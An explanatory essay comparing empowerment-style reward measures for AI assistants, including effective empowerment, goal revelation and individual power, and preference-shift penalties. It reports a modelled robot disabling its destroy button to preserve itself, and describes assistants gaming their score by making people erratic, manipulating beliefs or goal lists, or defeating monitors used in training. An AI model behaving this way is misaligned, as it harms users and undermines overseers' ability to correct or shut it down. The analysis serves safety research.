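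The calculation has to take both her choices and their probabilities from the record. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* fixes only the probabilities, which come from a pre-trained language model π̂, while the text comes from a programmer. Averaged over many samples, its estimate of the programmer's entropy is

H(π_H) + D_KL(π_H ‖ π̂),

where π_H is the programmer's own policy. The second term grows as the programmer's writing departs from what the model expects. With live users, this estimate would reward strange writing even more than the true entropy would. The published method avoids the problem because it trains only on finished programs.

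Another option is to keep effective empowerment and subtract a penalty when the person's habits change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar penalty to changes in preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase engagement by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. To discourage this, the designers list "safe shifts", or changes they trust. They compare how much users value the recommended items with how much those users would have valued them after a safe shift, and penalize the difference.

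The simplest baseline is no change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people's preferences also change without interference. Their alternative is the way preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random, which approximates having no recommender. In their simulations, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences toward a single spot. By their measure, it did 35% worse than a shortsighted recommender, which in turn did 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifts not counted as safe. The penalized recommender still produced engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will also penalize some harmless policies.

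For habits, a natural penalty is a weight λ times the divergence between the new choice probabilities and the old ones. Moving the woman from her 99% habit to coin tossing adds 0.919 bits of effective empowerment and 2.33 bits of divergence, so the penalty for the complete change exceeds the gain if λ is above about 0.39. But no finite λ makes it best to leave her at 99%, because close to the old habit the divergence grows slowly while the score rises steeply. With λ = 1, the robot does best by getting her to go left 91% of the time, and with λ = 10, 98.5% of the time.

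A penalty proportional to the size of the change could do that if it subtracted more than 0.066 bits per percentage point. It would still fail for someone who always goes left, because the first small deviation from that habit raises the score at an unlimited rate.

The harder problem is that the penalty also applies to new habits the person welcomes. Suppose the robot repairs the garden door, and the woman starts going to the garden on about half the days because she enjoys it. If the robot can't predict which days she will go, it can't distinguish her from someone who decides by tossing a coin, so the penalty is the same 2.33 bits. Comparing her habits with how they would have developed without the robot doesn't help, because the door would have stayed shut. A heavily penalized robot might therefore leave the door broken or never mention the garden.

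*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes the same effect for preferences and calls it "reward lock-in". In one example, developers train a therapy chatbot on what a user wants at the start. If he initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Anyone choosing a baseline for habits faces the same difficulty.

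### Leaving out the assistant's influence, or everything except goals

Developers could also condition the score on everything the assistant has done so far. This removes the reward for complete obedience but not for partial obedience, as in the flashing light example. It also doesn't remove the reward for randomness. When she tosses a coin, nothing the robot did predicts the result, so she still scores a full bit.

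Conditioning can also penalize good advice. Suppose the robot lights a fire in one of the two rooms each morning, and the woman wants to sit by it. If the robot tells her which room it chose, its message predicts where she goes, so the score is zero. If it says nothing, she has to guess, and the score is one bit.

A more direct remedy is to subtract goal-blind influence, which leaves goal revelation. Coin tossing then adds nothing to the score, and mistakes lower it. But developers can't calculate goal revelation from recordings of states and actions alone. They also need a list of goals the person might have, a probability for each, and a model of what she would do to pursue each one, and they have to divide the record into periods in which her goal stays the same.

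Each of these inputs can cause errors. If the cellar isn't on the list of goals, a deliberate trip there looks like a mistake. The probabilities are a bigger risk. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix them before the interaction starts, so the robot can't affect them. If developers instead kept updating them from the woman's recent behavior, the robot could increase its reward by making her goals less consistent, rather than her actions more random. The score is zero if she always wants the garden, but one bit if the robot persuades her to want the study half the time. Goal revelation also can't detect swapped wires that take her to the wrong room every time.

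### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham start from what people can attain. Their measure, individual power, uses a model of what a person would do if she wanted each possible goal g. If the goal already holds in state s, her capability C(s, g) is 1. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ_h · E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor below 1. It is zero if the interaction ends before she reaches the goal. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals:

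I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favors reliability, because raising a probability to a power above 1 shrinks a low probability by a larger factor than a high one. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which gives −log₂ k bits when chance alone decides which of k outcomes occurs.

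Random action lowers a person's individual power because it makes them less likely to achieve their goal, whatever it is. The table compares the measures for a woman who wants the left room 99% of the time and makes no mistakes until she starts choosing rooms by coin toss. Individual power is calculated with ζ = 2, the two rooms as the only goals, and no discounting.

| Measure, in bits | Right door locked | Right door unlocked | Unlocked, and she tosses a coin |
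|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Capacity-based empowerment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment with stored habits | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Individual power | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only individual power both gives full credit for unlocking the door and falls by more than that credit when she becomes erratic. She seldom wants the right room, but the measure depends on whether she could get there if she did. Acting randomly can raise her individual power only when she would otherwise do worse than chance, as she would just after someone swapped the wires.

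The model of her behavior can also make her reliability depend on the situation. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot then has a reason to seek situations in which people choose more reliably (with a higher β). For someone with a settled aim, effective empowerment can create the opposite incentive, to seek situations in which that person chooses less reliably.

#### How many options to offer

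Individual power also limits how many options the robot offers. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that chooses a number k and then lets a person pick one of k actions, each of which attains a different goal. She is Boltzmann-rational, and the action she wants is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. She therefore picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Her individual power is

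log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ].

The first term grows as the menu gets longer, and the second falls because she makes more mistakes. The sum is largest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives 6.4, and the best whole number is six. The next table uses the same values, with all k goals equally likely.

| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Individual power | Effective empowerment and capacity |
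|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

Effective empowerment equals capacity in every row because her wishes and mistakes together spread her choices evenly over the menu. It therefore keeps rising even when she almost never gets what she wants. Individual power avoids this, but the menu it ranks highest still leaves her with the wrong option 40% of the time. A designer who finds that error rate too high would have to raise ζ, which is a value judgment and not something the robot can measure.

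Mistakes also affect how quickly the robot should obey. In another model by Heitzig and Potham, a person orders one of two things and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. With γ_h = 0.99, individual power is highest if the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. Asking raises the discounted chance that she gets what she wanted from 89% to 96%. A robot that maximizes capacity has no reason to ask, because its score ignores mistakes.

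*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes a small simulation of a robot and a person in a grid. A locked door stood between the person and a goal unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, which shows that the measure can produce useful help without knowledge of the actual goal. The simulation didn't test what happens when people change, because the algorithm first learned how the person behaved and then held that behavior fixed.

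#### What can go wrong with individual power

The measure is reliable only if its model of the person is accurate. Suppose the robot assumes β = 3 when the true value is 2. It offers a person 19 options and expects her to choose correctly 53% of the time, but she does so only 29% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of human behavior. A robot whose model overstated people's reliability would report high power for people who were struggling. It could then make someone erratic without losing reward, because the score would depend on the model rather than the person's actual behavior.

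The robot may also manipulate beliefs, for example by giving people false expectations about each other that lead everyone to a better outcome. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the robot's own model predicts. This penalty would discourage such lies only to the extent that the model is accurate.

The list of goals is another weakness. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could misspecify or manipulate the list. Suppose it contains ten separate spots in the garden but only one entry each for the study and the room she is already in. Ignoring discounting, opening the garden door then adds about 3.5 bits, while opening the study door adds one. A robot that could influence the list would gain by adding variations of whatever was easy to provide. Ruiz-Serra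 and colleagues likewise say that a robot maximizing individual power can game the choice of goals.

Counting every possible state as a goal, an option Heitzig and Potham consider, would take that choice away from the robot. But in three steps, a person can produce 64 arrangements of the switchboard's seven switches. If each arrangement is a goal, the working switches give her 6 bits of individual power, ignoring discounting, while the open doors give her only 2.3 bits, so the robot would again keep her out of every room. Individual power therefore avoids capacity's failure to account for goals only if someone supplies a reasonable list of them.

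The robot also has an incentive to preserve itself. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot disables the destroy button under most settings, because destruction would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working.

Developers can reduce some of these risks by not fully maximizing the measure. Heitzig and Potham recommend that the robot choose higher-scoring actions more often but not always, since their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. They also describe using power as a limit, where the robot pursues another task, such as helping its user with a request, and avoids actions expected to lower people's long-term power below its present level. The robot would have no reason to keep raising the score, though in some situations no available action may satisfy the limit. Effective empowerment would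 work badly as a limit because a person who settled into a comfortable routine would appear to lose power, and a robot could offset the measured loss from a locked door by making her more erratic.

### Monitoring instead of training

A developer could also leave such scores out of the reward and use them only to check on a deployed assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for this purpose. It needs two averages from the records. P is the share of periods in which the person attains the goal she is pursuing. K is the average number of goals that come true in a period, whether or not she wanted them. With N equally likely candidate goals, q = K/N is the success rate expected by chance. They prove that

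goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

Unlike B(s), the lower bound based on individual power, this one allows several goals to be met at once. It also doesn't require guessing how she would pursue goals she doesn't have.

Suppose a person has one of four possible goals, and exactly one of the four comes true in each period. The bound is 1.37 bits if she succeeds 90% of the time, 0.40 bits at 60%, and zero at 25%, the rate expected by chance. If she never succeeds, it rises again to 0.42 bits, because whichever goal comes true is ruled out as hers. A developer who looked only at the bound would rate complete failure slightly above a 60% success rate, so the success rate has to be reported alongside it.

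Ruiz-Serra and colleagues insist that the bound be used only for measurement, not training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts it. An assistant rewarded for a high P could steer people toward easy goals or influence how they report what they wanted. Using the monitor also requires someone to record what each person was trying to do. For a coding assistant, that might mean asking programmers for their goals at the start of a session and checking the result at the end.

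Yang and colleagues used empowerment similarly to measure losses to a bystander, whose score was not part of the assistant's reward in their main experiments. Their calculation assumes random movement, so the bystander's habits don't distort it. A monitor based on people's actual choices would be less reliable. If an assistant blocked a bystander's route and also left him wandering in confusion, the wandering could hide the effect of the blocked route.

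Some of this checking can happen before deployment. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past users to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. In their simulation, it did almost as well as a method given the true rules of preference change. With real users, the predictions would be most trustworthy if the records came from many different recommenders. A similar model could predict whether an assistant will make people's choices more random in situations they already face, if the records include people who adapted to earlier assistants.

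Monitoring works only while its results stay out of training. If a company tests twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best reading, it is still optimizing the measurement, and the selection effects that Krueger and colleagues found could return. Monitoring also cannot prevent harm, because it detects a problem only after people have begun to fail more often. Someone still has to find out why and be willing to withdraw the assistant.
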